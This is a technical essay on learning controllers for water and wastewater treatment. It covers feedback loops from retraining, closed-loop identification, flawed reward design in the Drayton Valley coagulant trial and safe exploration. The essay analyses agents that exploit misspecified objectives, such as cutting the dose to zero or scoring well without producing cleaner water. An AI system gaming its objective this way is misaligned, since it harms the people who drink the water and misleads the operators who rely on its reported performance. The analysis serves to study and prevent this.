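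Pessimism does not protect against confounding, because it depends on how often operators gave a dose when the recorded readings looked the same. At the imaginary plant, 14 mg/L occurs regularly in the records, always followed by clear water. Without a reading of organic load, a mildly pessimistic method would treat it as a well-tested dose and choose it every day. At a load of 8, the turbidity would reach 2.0 NTU. Estimating the policy's performance from the same records would not reveal the problem.

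A larger α would move the policy closer to the operators' most common dose. If that dose were 20 mg/L, the turbidity at a load of 8 would be 1.4 NTU. That is safer than 2.0 NTU but worse than the 0.8 NTU the operators get because they know which water they are treating.

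## What happens when a model retrains on data it helped to produce

Operators chose the doses in the records discussed so far. Once a model takes over dosing, the new records contain the doses it chose, and the next version trains on them. Utilities retrain models to keep up with changes in the river, but retraining on these records can make a model worse while its measured error stays low.

### A dose model that copies itself

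When operators set the dose, a dose model's prediction error is the difference between its prediction and the dose they chose after looking at the floc and running jar tests. Once the model sets the dose, the recorded dose is the model's own output, so the error is zero whether the dose was right or wrong.

Retraining on data the model helped to produce can preserve its mistakes. Suppose a dirty turbidity sensor starts to read low and the model adds too little coagulant. The new records pair low readings with low doses, which matches the relationship the model already learned. If operators had set the dose, they might have noticed the weak floc and added more coagulant, and the next version of the model would have learned from their correction.

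Small errors can also build up. Many fitting methods shrink a model's coefficients slightly towards zero to prevent overfitting. Suppose a dose model starts with the Irish EPA's coefficient of 0.050 mg/L of aluminium for each unit of colour, and each monthly retraining shrinks it by 2%. If the training doses came from operators, the coefficient would stay at about 0.049, because each fit would start from the same target. If they come from the model, the shrinkage compounds, and after a year the coefficient is

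0.050 × 0.98¹² ≈ 0.039

For water 50 colour units above average, the extra dose falls from 2.5 to about 2.0 mg/L. Each version differs from the previous one by only 2%, so the error on recent records stays very small.

Including operators' corrections in the training data doesn't necessarily solve this. At the imaginary plant described earlier, suppose organic loads of 2, 5 and 8 are equally common and need doses of 14, 20 and 26 mg/L. The model can't measure the load, so it always gives 20. Operators step in only when the water looks bad, at a load of 8, and raise the dose to 26. They leave the easy water alone, although it is getting too much coagulant. The average dose in the new records is

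(20 + 20 + 26) / 3 = 22

so a model retrained on them gives 22. The next version gives 23.3 and the one after that 24.2, and the dose keeps climbing towards 26. Every correction was right, but operators made them only in one direction.

Jar tests on a fixed schedule avoid both problems, because they take place whether or not the water looks unusual and their results don't depend on the model's dose. The tester should not centre the range of test doses on the model's dose, though, or the best dose in the test will tend to be close to it. One test a day gives 365 results a year, compared with more than 500,000 one-minute plant records. Engineers would therefore have to give the jar tests much more weight in training, or reserve them for checking the model. If the model's error against plant doses falls while its error against jar tests rises, the model is probably learning from its own earlier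 doses.

### What a steady controller hides

Outcome models, which predict water quality from the dose, have a different problem. Let y be how far the streaming current signal is above its target, and u how far the dose is above its usual level. A simple model of the next reading is

y(t+1) = a × y(t) + b × u(t)

Here a is the share of a deviation that persists, and b is the effect of the dose. Suppose the controller lowers the dose in proportion to the deviation, so that u(t) = −k × y(t). Then

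y(t+1) = (a − bk) × y(t)

The records now reveal only the combined quantity a − bk. With k = 0.8, these three pairs of values give identical forecasts:

| a | b | a − 0.8b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.58 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The records lack excitation, which is variation in the dose that is independent of plant conditions. Random disturbances don't supply it, because they make the dose vary only in step with the signal.

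This does no harm as long as k stays at 0.8. The danger comes when software uses the retrained model to choose a new k. To cancel a deviation in one step, it would set k = a/b. If the true values are 0.90 and 0.5, the right choice is 1.8. If retraining settles on 0.58 and 0.1 instead, the software will choose 5.8, and the real plant will multiply each deviation by

0.90 − 0.5 × 5.8 = −2

A deviation of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8, until the dose hits the PLC's limits.

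Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, analysed an example of this kind and showed that knowing k doesn't help. They also pointed out that engineers can't generally confirm from the same data that they have found the true system.

Their results show that a more complex controller or a longer delay can make a and b separately identifiable. If the dose in the example took one extra step to act, the next reading would depend on the current reading through a and on the previous one through −bk, so random disturbances would let engineers estimate both. Treatment plants have long delays, but engineers need to know the structure of the process in advance, and the delay at a plant changes with the flow.

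Feedback can also bias the estimates even when the data vary enough. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, explain that the controller makes the system's input correlate with the noise in its output, and that a suitable noise model can avoid the resulting bias. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) demonstrates this with 10,000 measurements from a known system. A model with the right process structure is very different from the true system when it has no noise model, but very close when it includes one. The course lists water treatment among the fields where data usually come from normal operation under feedback.

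Neural networks have the same weakness. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that fitting a model directly to closed-loop data can fail to recover the true system even with infinite data.

One remedy is to change the controller temporarily. If the plant also runs with k = 0.4, the true system gives a − 0.4b = 0.7. Subtracting the earlier result, a − 0.8b = 0.5, leaves 0.4b = 0.2, so b is 0.5 and a is 0.9. Gustavsson and colleagues showed that switching between two suitably different controllers is enough to identify a process with one input and one output.

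Another remedy is to add small random changes to the dose. For a simple process with a limit on how much the output may vary, Gustavsson and colleagues found that the most informative experiment combined tight feedback control with added random variation. A plant therefore doesn't have to switch off its controller to learn the effect of the dose.

The time this takes depends mainly on the size of the changes. Suppose each extra 1 mg/L of coagulant lowers settled turbidity by 0.1 NTU, and other causes make turbidity vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 NTU. Every three hours, software randomly raises or lowers the dose by 0.5 mg/L. If the other causes are independent from one period to the next, the standard error of the estimated effect after n periods is about

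0.1 / (0.5 × √n)

Reducing this to 0.01 NTU per mg/L, a tenth of the effect, takes 400 periods, or 50 days. With changes of 1 mg/L, it would take about 12 days. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of water that arrived during the experiment, and the plant would first have to show that the changes were safe.

Engineers should base the estimate on the random changes rather than the total dose, which still includes the controller's response to the water. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to neural models by fitting them to an outside signal that is independent of the noise. This reduces the bias from feedback, but in general it removes the bias only for linear systems.

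### Forecasts that change the water

A controller also changes which conditions appear in the records. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

At a water treatment plant, acting on a good forecast often prevents the outcome it predicted. A model forecasts high turbidity, the controller adds coagulant, and the water stays clear. The records then show muddy river water followed by clear treated water. If engineers retrain the model on these records without accounting for the extra coagulant, it may learn that muddy river water is harmless and stop forecasting the high turbidity that triggers the extra dose.

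Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that the plant produces while using that model. Each retraining chooses the parameters that would have had the lowest average loss on the latest data:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t)

Here z is a record and ℓ is the loss, such as the squared forecast error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

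ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, so when it is high, the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the model settles faster when it affects the data less.

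Consider a model that forecasts a single turbidity, θ, with a loss of half the squared error, which makes γ and β both 1. Without extra coagulant the water would settle to 1.5 NTU. The controller responds to the forecast by lowering turbidity by s NTU for each 1 NTU predicted, so the result is

1.5 − s × θ

and this becomes the next model's forecast. The sensitivity ε equals s. If s is 0.5 and the first forecast is 1.5 NTU, later forecasts are 0.75, 1.13 and 0.94, and they settle at 1.0. If s is 1 and the first forecast is 1.0, the forecasts alternate between 0.5 and 1.0 forever. If s is greater than 1, the swings grow.

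Retraining can reach a stable point at which the water is still too cloudy. When s is 0.5, the model ends up forecasting 1.0 NTU and the water comes out at exactly 1.0 NTU. A plant with a target of 0.5 NTU then misses it every day, and further retraining will not change anything because the forecast is already perfect.

A stable model may not even have the lowest forecast error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose odds shift towards the model's prediction. With a bias of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.2, retraining settles on a parameter of 0.25, but 0.33 would give the lowest error. The larger value pushes the outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. At a treatment plant, a model could score well by making the water more predictable without making it cleaner.

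The same theory applies to a dose model retrained on its own doses. If the model raises its dose by 1 mg/L, the doses in its next training data also rise by 1 mg/L, so ε is 1. This is the limit for squared error, so the guarantee no longer holds, and retraining returns whatever dose model it started with. When operators correct a third of the doses, ε falls to 2/3 and retraining settles, but in the earlier example it settles at 26 mg/L, which is too much for most of the water.

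Slower updates help when the model overshoots. In the turbidity example with s = 1, moving the forecast halfway towards the new data takes it from 1.0 to 0.75 NTU, where it stays. They don't help when each change in the model pushes the data further in the same direction. If a retraining procedure adds a 5% safety margin to the recorded dose every month, the dose rises by 80% in a year, and still by 34% if updates are made at half speed. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example of this kind where the parameters diverge however small the updates are.

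The theorem is hard to apply directly to a waterworks. It assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally lack, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to settle if any of the assumptions fails. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, but a river can change while the model stays the same. Retraining may still work well in practice, but a utility can't use the theorem to prove that it will.

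### Drift and bursts in adaptive control

The nearest precedent is adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots that could handle a wide range of flying conditions. By around 1980, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable.

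Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that these proofs relied on unrealistic assumptions. Real equipment has fast dynamics that the model omits and is always subject to disturbances. The algorithms adjusted their parameters by adding up a product of errors and signals over time, so a persistent disturbance could keep pushing a parameter in one direction. In one simulation, the output appeared to settle while a controller parameter kept drifting, until the system became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

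Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) described sudden bursts of bad behaviour that die away. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain them using the same equation as the streaming current example. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the loop is stable when a − bk lies between −1 and 1, so k must stay below 3.8. During a quiet period, the data contain too little information to determine k, and small disturbances can make it drift.

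As k approaches 3.8, each deviation is followed by another of almost the same size and opposite sign, so the output starts to oscillate. The algorithm uses the new information from the oscillation to correct k, and the output settles. Then the drift can begin again. Operators would see a long period of good control interrupted by a violent swing with no obvious cause.

*Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, a set of slides by Åström, gives an example with one estimated parameter. The parameter's true value is 1.5, but the model omits a constant disturbance of 0.9 in the process, so the estimate settles at 2.4. The output is still exactly on target and doesn't reveal the error. Åström's equations imply that this steady state becomes unstable if the disturbance rises above about 0.95, and the slides show bursts in an unstable case.

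Engineers kept using adaptive control after these discoveries, but they held the parameters within fixed bounds, altered the update rules to stop drift, or added enough variation to the inputs. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the variation has to be large relative to the disturbances, so very small dose changes may not be enough at a plant that draws from a turbulent river. They stress that a controller can perform well without learning the true parameters. According to a published review of Anderson's paper, algorithms in a 1981 textbook avoid bursting altogether.

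The precedent applies most directly to software that sets doses and updates itself every few seconds, as supporters of continual learning propose. With nightly retraining, engineers have time to inspect a new version before it takes control. The PLC's limits would also restrict the size of a burst, but a dose swinging between those limits could still produce badly treated water.

### Recording who or what set each dose

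These remedies work only if engineers can tell which doses the model chose. An ordinary plant log that stores only the delivered dose doesn't show this. For each dose, the log should also record the model version, the dose the model proposed, any random change made to it, and whether a person, the model, the fallback controller or a PLC limit determined the final value. If an operator chose the dose, the log should record whether they had seen the model's proposal first.

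Engineers can then treat each kind of record differently when they retrain:

| Source of the dose | Training a dose model | Estimating the dose's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jar test | Use as an independent label | Use for the kinds of water tested |
| Operator who had not seen the model's dose | Use as a label | Check for hidden conditions that influenced the choice |
| Operator correcting the model | Allow for corrections being more common in difficult water | Same check, since corrections often respond to such conditions |
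| Model | Do not use as a label | Use any random changes |
| PLC limit | Do not use as a label | Use with care, since limits often apply in extreme conditions |

The log also prevents the subtler mistake of retraining on doses that the PLC has capped. Suppose the model recommends 70 mg/L in a flood and the PLC caps the dose at 60. A model retrained on delivered doses will learn to recommend 60, and operators will no longer see that the original recommendation was above the limit.

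If engineers test each new version before it takes control, they should include scheduled jar tests and compare the new version with the original model as well as the latest one. The colour coefficient in the earlier example fell by only 2% a month, so every version would have passed a 5% limit on monthly changes. By the end of the year, a comparison with the original would have shown a drop of more than 20%.

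The plant results described so far don't show how large these effects are in practice. The Alberta group's comparisons used replayed data, which can't reveal them, and the figures from K-water and Jacobs don't separate the effect of retraining from everything else that changed.

A utility could measure the effect by keeping a frozen copy of the original model that proposes doses but doesn't apply them. Staff would compare both models' doses with the same scheduled jar tests. If the retrained model's doses moved further from the jar test results than the frozen model's did, retraining would be making the model worse. Staff could test whether the model's own doses were the cause by retraining a second copy only on jar tests and doses that operators chose independently.

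## Whether the objective captures safe water

A controller with perfect forecasts can still produce bad water if its objective leaves out something important. Liu gives the clear goal of "providing clean water" as the main reason treatment plants suit reinforcement learning, but the Alberta team had to rewrite its objective partway through the project because the first version omitted a strictly regulated quantity.

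### The Drayton Valley dosing trial

The team's trial in the winter of 2021 is an early documented case of a learning agent dosing real water. The pilot plant at Drayton Valley takes the same raw water as the main plant and treats it by the same methods, but sends the treated water to the drain. Liu argues that built-in safety layers make plants safe places for an agent to explore, though in this trial nobody drank the water.

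The agent controlled a pump that added polyaluminium chloride, a coagulant, ahead of a membrane filter. Every three seconds, the agent could raise or lower the dosing rate by 0.5 mL a minute or leave it unchanged, within a range of 0 to 10 mL a minute. A one-second interval would have been too short for the pump to reach each new rate.

The learning method was Expected Sarsa, which estimates the total future reward of each action. After each step, it corrects the estimate using the reward it has just received plus the average value of the possible next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take them. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it picked one at random. Its reward at each step was

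−dose, when filtered turbidity was below 0.3 NTU

−dose − 114.3 × (turbidity − 0.3), otherwise

with the dose in mL a minute. Operators and engineers had told the team that 0.3 NTU was the maximum allowed.

In all five runs, the agent cut the coagulant dose to zero, which was optimal under the reward as written. Ice and snow were keeping contaminants out of the source water, so the filtered water stayed below 0.3 NTU without coagulant, and adding any lowered the score.

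But the reward did not account for organic matter. *Sodium Hypochlorite Pre-Oxidation as a Key Contributor to Trihalomethane Formation* notes that coagulation also helps to remove it. Clear winter water can still contain dissolved organic matter, which a turbidity sensor doesn't detect. When operators dose the water with coagulant, low turbidity is a fair sign that they have removed organic matter too. The agent achieved low turbidity without coagulant, so the low reading no longer indicated that organic matter had been removed.

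The reward had another fault, which the clean winter water didn't expose. The agent lost 10 points for each step it ran the pump at full speed, but only 114.3 × 0.08 = 9.1 points for water at 0.38 NTU. If meeting the limit had required full speed, the agent would have scored higher by leaving the water at 0.38 NTU.

Liu identifies different defects. Conversations with engineers and operators revealed that regulators strictly control free chlorine, the chlorine still available to disinfect the water, and the reward ignored it. The team had also sent the agent's commands to the wrong setting, the maximum permitted dose instead of the dose setpoint. The plant calculated the pump's actual rate as

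10 × setpoint / maximum

and ran the pump at the full 10 mL a minute if the maximum was below the setpoint. With a setpoint of 2, a maximum of 10 gives 2 mL a minute, a maximum of 4 gives 5, and a maximum of 1 gives 10. Lowering the maximum therefore raises the dose.

Liu says the team could still control the dose through this setting, though less directly. A learning agent can adapt to a reversed control if its reward depends on the dose the pump delivers. If the reward had used the commanded value, the agent could have earned a perfect score while the pump ran at full speed. The reward more likely used the delivered dose, since the agent's inputs included the pump's dosing rate, but a graph of rising reward would look the same in both cases.

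### Organic carbon as a stand-in for chlorine

The pilot plant had no free chlorine sensor, so the team added its organic carbon reading to the reward. The reading is relevant because organic matter uses up chlorine, as *The Influence of Some Physicochemical Parameters of Surface Waters on the Formation of Trihalomethanes* confirms. The sensor measures how much ultraviolet light passes through the water, so a higher reading means less organic matter. The new reward subtracted three penalties:

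| Reading, x | Range without a penalty | Penalty outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered turbidity, in NTU | Below 0.1 | 5 + 111.11 × (x − 0.1) |
| Share of ultraviolet light passing through | Above 0.9 | 5 + 50 × (0.9 − x) |
| Dose, in mL a minute | 0 only | 0.1 × x |

The 5-point penalty for leaving the safe range corrects the earlier imbalance. The penalty for the full dose is now only 1 point a step, so the dose is worth giving if it promptly brings either reading back into range. The lower turbidity threshold matches the operators' practice.

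Liu calls the organic carbon reading a rough proxy for free chlorine. The reading wouldn't change if the chlorine pump failed, and it would barely change if ammonia levels rose, which also uses up chlorine but adds very little ultraviolet absorption.

The second agent used Double DQN, a neural-network method designed to stop noisy rewards from inflating its estimates. Its reward did not improve over 12,000 steps, or about ten hours. In another run, with three minutes between decisions, the reward rose. Liu warns that luck or drier weather could explain the increase, and the team had no baseline policy for comparison.

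### Delays of minutes, hours and days

To measure how quickly the plant responds, the team switched the pump from 0 to 10 mL a minute. The organic carbon reading began to change about 30 minutes later and levelled off after about three hours. Too much coagulant also clogs the membrane, which can take days to become apparent. For an agent that acts every three seconds, the shortest of these delays is

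30 × 60 / 3 = 600 steps

After the agent acts, it takes 600 more actions before the reading changes, and it then has to work out which earlier action caused the change. The full effect takes about 3,600 steps to appear. The turbidity and organic carbon sensors also measure only every five minutes. The agent acts 100 times between readings, and it needs only 20 actions to move the pump from zero to full speed.

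The first agent could not have learned about organic carbon even if its reward had included it. It trained only while the plant was producing water, about 20 minutes at a time, so each episode ended before the dose could affect the reading. The second agent trained continuously but stored only its latest 256 steps, or 12.8 minutes, so its memory never held both a change in dose and the response to it. Liu suggests a larger memory as a possible remedy.

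Delay can also change which dose earns the most reward. The first agent used a discount of 0.99 per step, so a reward 600 steps away counted for only 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.24%, of its full value. Suppose the second agent used the same discount, and that a permanent increase of 0.5 mL a minute would bring a slightly low organic carbon reading back into range. The extra coagulant costs 0.05 points a step, starting immediately, for a discounted total of

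0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5

Avoiding the penalty is worth about 5 points a step, but only from step 600:

0.0024 × 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.2

An agent with a perfect model of the plant would therefore leave the water out of range. If it made decisions every three minutes, the delay would be only 10 steps and the benefit would rise to about 452 points, so it would choose the higher dose under the same reward and discount.

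A longer interval between decisions would make the agent plan further ahead, which more training can't do, but it would leave fewer decisions to learn from. Ten hours of operation provides 12,000 decisions at three-second intervals, 200 at three-minute intervals and only 20 at half-hour intervals. The alternative is to keep the short interval and raise the discount factor to about 0.9999, so that the agent plans about eight hours ahead. Coblin's work at the same plant suggests this would be hard, since predictions there were too inaccurate even over much shorter horizons.

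### Disinfection against by-products

Adding more chlorine improves disinfection but can create more by-products, so an objective for chlorine dosing has to balance two health risks.

Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, trained neural networks to control chlorine injection at five points in a simulated pipe network. The training objectives were to keep chlorine between 0.2 and 0.4 mg/L at 17 sensors, spread it evenly, avoid sudden changes in injection, and use as little chlorine as possible. They left infection risk out of training because it depends on random contamination events, and calculated it only when they evaluated the finished controllers. They accounted for by-products only indirectly, through the upper limit on chlorine.

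In this selection of their results, lower scores are better:

| Controller | Chlorine outside limits | Chlorine used | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant injection, 0.3 mg/L | 0.114 | 1,296 | 5.160 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.114 | 3,637 | 5.160 |
| Evolved network, objectives added in stages | 0.463 | 484,300 | 3.627 |
| Random injection, up to 10,000 mg/L | 16.673 | 21,650,000 | 0.106 |

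Earlier controllers injected almost no chlorine, so the researchers penalised low chlorine five times as heavily as high chlorine. PPO still injected almost none. It kept chlorine closer to the limits than the evolved network did, but its infection risk was 42% higher.

Monsia and colleagues think the noisy combined reward probably caused the collapse, but the objective may also have contributed. Water enters the network with 0.4–0.6 mg/L of chlorine, so on ordinary days the readings stay fairly close to the limits even without injections. Extra chlorine is most valuable during contamination, which the controller can't detect directly and the objective doesn't include.

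The researchers also tried introducing the objectives in five different orders. The order that began with chlorine limits and cost produced the best scores on all four trained objectives and the worst infection risk, 5.14. This was a simulation of one network layout and one test scenario, but it shows that better scores on every trained objective can accompany a higher infection risk.

By-products are also hard to include in the objective because utilities rarely measure them. Pedregal-Montes, Jennings and colleagues (2026) studied the Ter plant, which supplies the Barcelona area, in *Integrating catchment, climate and reservoir drivers to estimate the risk of THM*. The plant's records contain daily measurements of organic carbon in the incoming water, but only weekly measurements of trihalomethanes, the most widely monitored group of by-products, in the treated water. A controller that acted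 every five minutes would make 2,016 decisions between trihalomethane measurements.

Water can also spend days in the pipes before it reaches a tap, so the operator aims for at most 50 µg/L of trihalomethanes when water leaves the plant, half the legal limit at the tap.

Some researchers estimate by-products from the chlorine dose instead. Sato, Belo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid machine learning model for disinfectant dosing in small-scale water treatment*, report that a learned model for a small Brazilian plant would lower the average chlorine dose from 1.45 to 1.20 mg/L and cut trihalomethanes by 17%. They did not measure that cut. Their formula assumes that trihalomethanes fall in proportion to the dose, from a starting level of 80 µg/L, which is the American regulatory limit:

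(1.45 − 1.20) / 1.45 × 80 ≈ 14 µg/L

The formula may be a reasonable rough estimate for a small change. As an objective, it would always favour less chlorine, and it ignores where in the plant the chlorine is added. *Sodium Hypochlorite Pre-Oxidation* compared two plants that draw on the same reservoir. At one, chlorine added at the start of treatment produced more than 75% of the final chloroform. The other used chlorine dioxide at that stage and formed much less chloroform. If the objective counted only the total chlorine dose, a controller would score no better by adding chlorine later, after treatment has removed some of the organic matter.

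### Less air, more nitrous oxide

Wastewater plants face a similar trade-off between energy and emissions. Aeration uses a lot of electricity, so reducing it saves money. But when oxygen runs low, bacteria can produce more nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas roughly 270 times as potent as carbon dioxide.

A common objective leaves this out. *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025) tests its controller on a standard simulated plant and minimises

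effluent quality index + 0.3 × operating cost index

where a higher quality index means more pollution. The controller would accept up to 3 more units of pollution to save 10 units of cost. The quality index covers pollutants that leave in the water, so nitrous oxide, which escapes into the air, doesn't affect the score.

*Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) examined 27 low-oxygen scenarios in a more extensive simulator, and 17 exceeded its nitrous oxide threshold. The ten acceptable scenarios saved a median of 2.41% of aeration energy, while the unacceptable ones saved up to 7.02%. Comparing a median with a maximum exaggerates the difference, but the paper also found that unsafe outcomes were concentrated where energy savings were largest. A controller that minimised energy alone would therefore tend to choose unsafe scenarios.

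### Hard limits and missing sensors

Engineers can avoid many of these trade-offs by keeping safety out of the score altogether. The controller then chooses the action a that would

minimise cost(a), subject to q₁(a) ≤ L₁, q₂(a) ≤ L₂, and so on

where each q is a safety-related quantity and each L is its limit. No saving can then justify breaking a limit, which would have fixed the problem with the water at 0.38 NTU. RLCore describes its commercial software in similar terms, as a "constrained, safe-by-design" form of reinforcement learning.

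This is a better design than a weighted score, but the optimiser will use any leeway the limits allow. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) combined limits on water quality with a requirement that the plant's net energy cost not exceed zero. As the researchers relaxed the quality limits, the controller found cheaper and cheaper strategies. For one quality target, it reduced the air supply to all five reactors below normal. The paper presents the cheaper strategies as a benefit, which is fair if the limits cover everything that matters. Without a limit on nitrous oxide, though, reducing the air supply could raise emissions of the gas while staying within every limit.

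Hard limits would not have changed the result of the winter trial at Drayton Valley either. Turbidity stayed below 0.3 NTU, so the cheapest permitted dose was still zero. Operators habitually add extra coagulant, which Liu describes as a buffer. The extra coagulant wastes chemicals but can also give some protection against problems that nobody included in the objective, and an optimiser would remove it.

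A hard limit also needs a measurement to enforce it. Free chlorine sensors exist, so the pilot plant could have filled that gap by installing one. Several other quantities that matter for health have no routine online sensor:

| Quantity | How utilities check it | What a controller can limit instead |
|---|---|---|
| *Cryptosporidium* and other microbes | Laboratory tests, which can take days | Turbidity, free chlorine and contact time |
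| Trihalomethanes | Laboratory samples, weekly at the Ter plant | Organic carbon, temperature and chlorine dose |
| Haloacetic acids, another group of by-products | Costly, complex laboratory analysis | Predictions from easier measurements |
| Contamination in the pipes | Samples and a few fixed sensors | Chlorine, pH and organic carbon at those sensors |

*Machine-learning prediction of DCAA and TCAA concentrations in drinking water* says researchers try to predict haloacetic acids because testing for them is costly and complex. *A Benchmark for Physics-informed Machine Learning of Chlorine Concentration States* warns that contamination in the pipes can go undetected in areas without sensors.

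A limit on a model's predictions is only as reliable as the model. In *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, the learned model predicted that 15 of the 17 unacceptable scenarios would stay within the nitrous oxide threshold, so a hard limit on its predictions would have allowed them. The paper also tested a check that splits each forecast at the moments when aeration changes and looks for disagreements. In a larger set of scenarios, this check stopped 93 of 187 wrongly approved plans and blocked only 16 of 653 safe ones, which is a useful improvement but still let about half of the bad plans through.

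For coagulant, a simpler safeguard is a minimum dose that the PLC enforces. Staff could set it using jar tests that measure organic carbon as well as turbidity. This would have stopped the Drayton Valley agent from cutting the dose to zero, and it would require no new sensor or forecast. It would waste some coagulant when a lower dose would be enough, and staff would have to repeat the tests as the river water changed.

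## Whether experiments on a live plant can be made safe

A minimum dose stops a controller from making the most dangerous choices, but it doesn't show what the permitted doses would do. Plant records often don't show this either, because operators rarely vary the dose independently of water quality. Someone has to vary it on purpose, which on a working plant means supplying people with water treated at a dose that hasn't been tested on that water.

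Liu defends experimenting on a live plant by pointing to its built-in safety layers. A PLC can block an excessive dose, stop a pump before a tank overflows and raise an alarm when turbidity passes a limit. Operators also already experiment, in a sense, whenever they choose a dose for river conditions they haven't seen before.

The opposing argument is that these layers protect equipment and enforce alarm limits, so they cover a health risk only if someone has installed a sensor and set a limit for it. The Drayton Valley agent's zero dose was within the pump's range and did not break the turbidity limit. The agent was also changing the maximum-dose setting, which is one of the plant's own limits, and a limit that the agent can change offers little protection.

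Liu's thesis also acknowledges that safety-critical fields such as healthcare prohibit unsafe actions, which usually restricts or rules out learning from scratch on the real system. Drinking water treatment is arguably safety-critical too. Researchers have developed several methods for experimenting within safety limits, with different guarantees.

### Limits that hold on average

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected value of some quantity, such as turbidity, within a limit. A common technique adds a penalty for exceeding the limit, then raises the penalty while the policy is over the limit and lowers it while the policy is under. The policy may therefore have to exceed the limit many times during training before the software finds the right penalty.

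Even after training, the guarantee usually applies only to an average. Suppose a policy produces filtered water at 0.2 NTU nine days out of ten and at 1.0 NTU on the tenth. Its average is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28 NTU

which satisfies an average limit of 0.3 NTU, although the water is far too cloudy one day in ten.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) raise this objection in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* to an earlier method that limits how far each update can move into untried settings. They were tuning the controller of a flying quadrotor, where a single bad setting could cause a crash, so they wanted every test to be safe.

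### Testing only doses that are probably safe

Their method extends an algorithm called SafeOpt. It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted turbidity for each dose and a standard deviation for that prediction. The standard deviation is small near doses the plant has already tried and grows further away. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with doses that engineers already know are safe.
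2. Calculate a pessimistic turbidity for every dose, such as the prediction plus two standard deviations.
3. Rule out any dose whose pessimistic turbidity is above the limit.
4. Of the remaining doses, consider those that could be the best or could show that more doses are safe, and test the most uncertain one.
5. Update the model with the result and repeat.

Suppose a plant has a limit of 0.3 NTU for filtered water and normally doses 20 mg/L of coagulant. Engineers want to know whether a lower dose would be enough. The table shows the model's predictions, with one standard deviation after the ± sign, before and after a test at 18 mg/L:

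| Dose (mg/L) | Prediction before (NTU) | Pessimistic value before | Prediction after (NTU) | Pessimistic value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 18 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.20 ± 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.24 ± 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.40 |

At first the software can't try 16 mg/L, even though it predicts only 0.20 NTU at that dose. The test at 18 mg/L reduces the model's uncertainty about nearby doses, so the software can then try 16 mg/L. Suppose that test gives 0.22 NTU, and the prediction for 14 mg/L becomes 0.27 ± 0.04 NTU. The pessimistic value for 14 mg/L is then 0.35 NTU, so the software stays at 16 mg/L.

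*BOATS* (2024), which used SafeOpt to control heat-driven sound waves, notes that this caution can make the algorithm miss safe settings that are separated from the starting point by unsafe ones. Coagulation can have such gaps because too much coagulant can give particles a new charge that keeps them apart, while a still higher dose forms a bulky floc that sweeps them up.

### Assumptions that a treatment plant breaks

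SafeOpt's guarantee is probabilistic. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) explains that certainty isn't possible when the safety limit depends on an unknown response and the measurements are noisy. According to *BOATS*, a margin of two standard deviations gives roughly 95% safety for each test. If a plant ran 200 tests exactly at that margin, about ten would break the limit. Most tests would have a wider margin, but a utility needs a guarantee that covers the whole series.

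Berkenkamp and colleagues provide one by replacing the 2 with

B + 4σ × √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here σ measures the noise, γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the response, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails at any point. B limits how irregular the true response can be, and engineers have to supply it in advance. This assumption suits a smooth curve but not a plant whose alkalinity suddenly runs out, because turbidity can then rise sharply over a small change in dose.

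Unmodelled covariates are a more common problem. The theory assumes that measurement errors average out to zero, but a condition the model leaves out can push every reading the same way for weeks. Suppose the organic matter in the example changes and adds 0.12 NTU at every dose. The water would still be within the limit at the old dose of 20 mg/L, at 0.27 NTU, but the experiment lowered the dose to 16 mg/L and so removed the margin that would have absorbed the change, leaving the water over the limit at 0.34 NTU.

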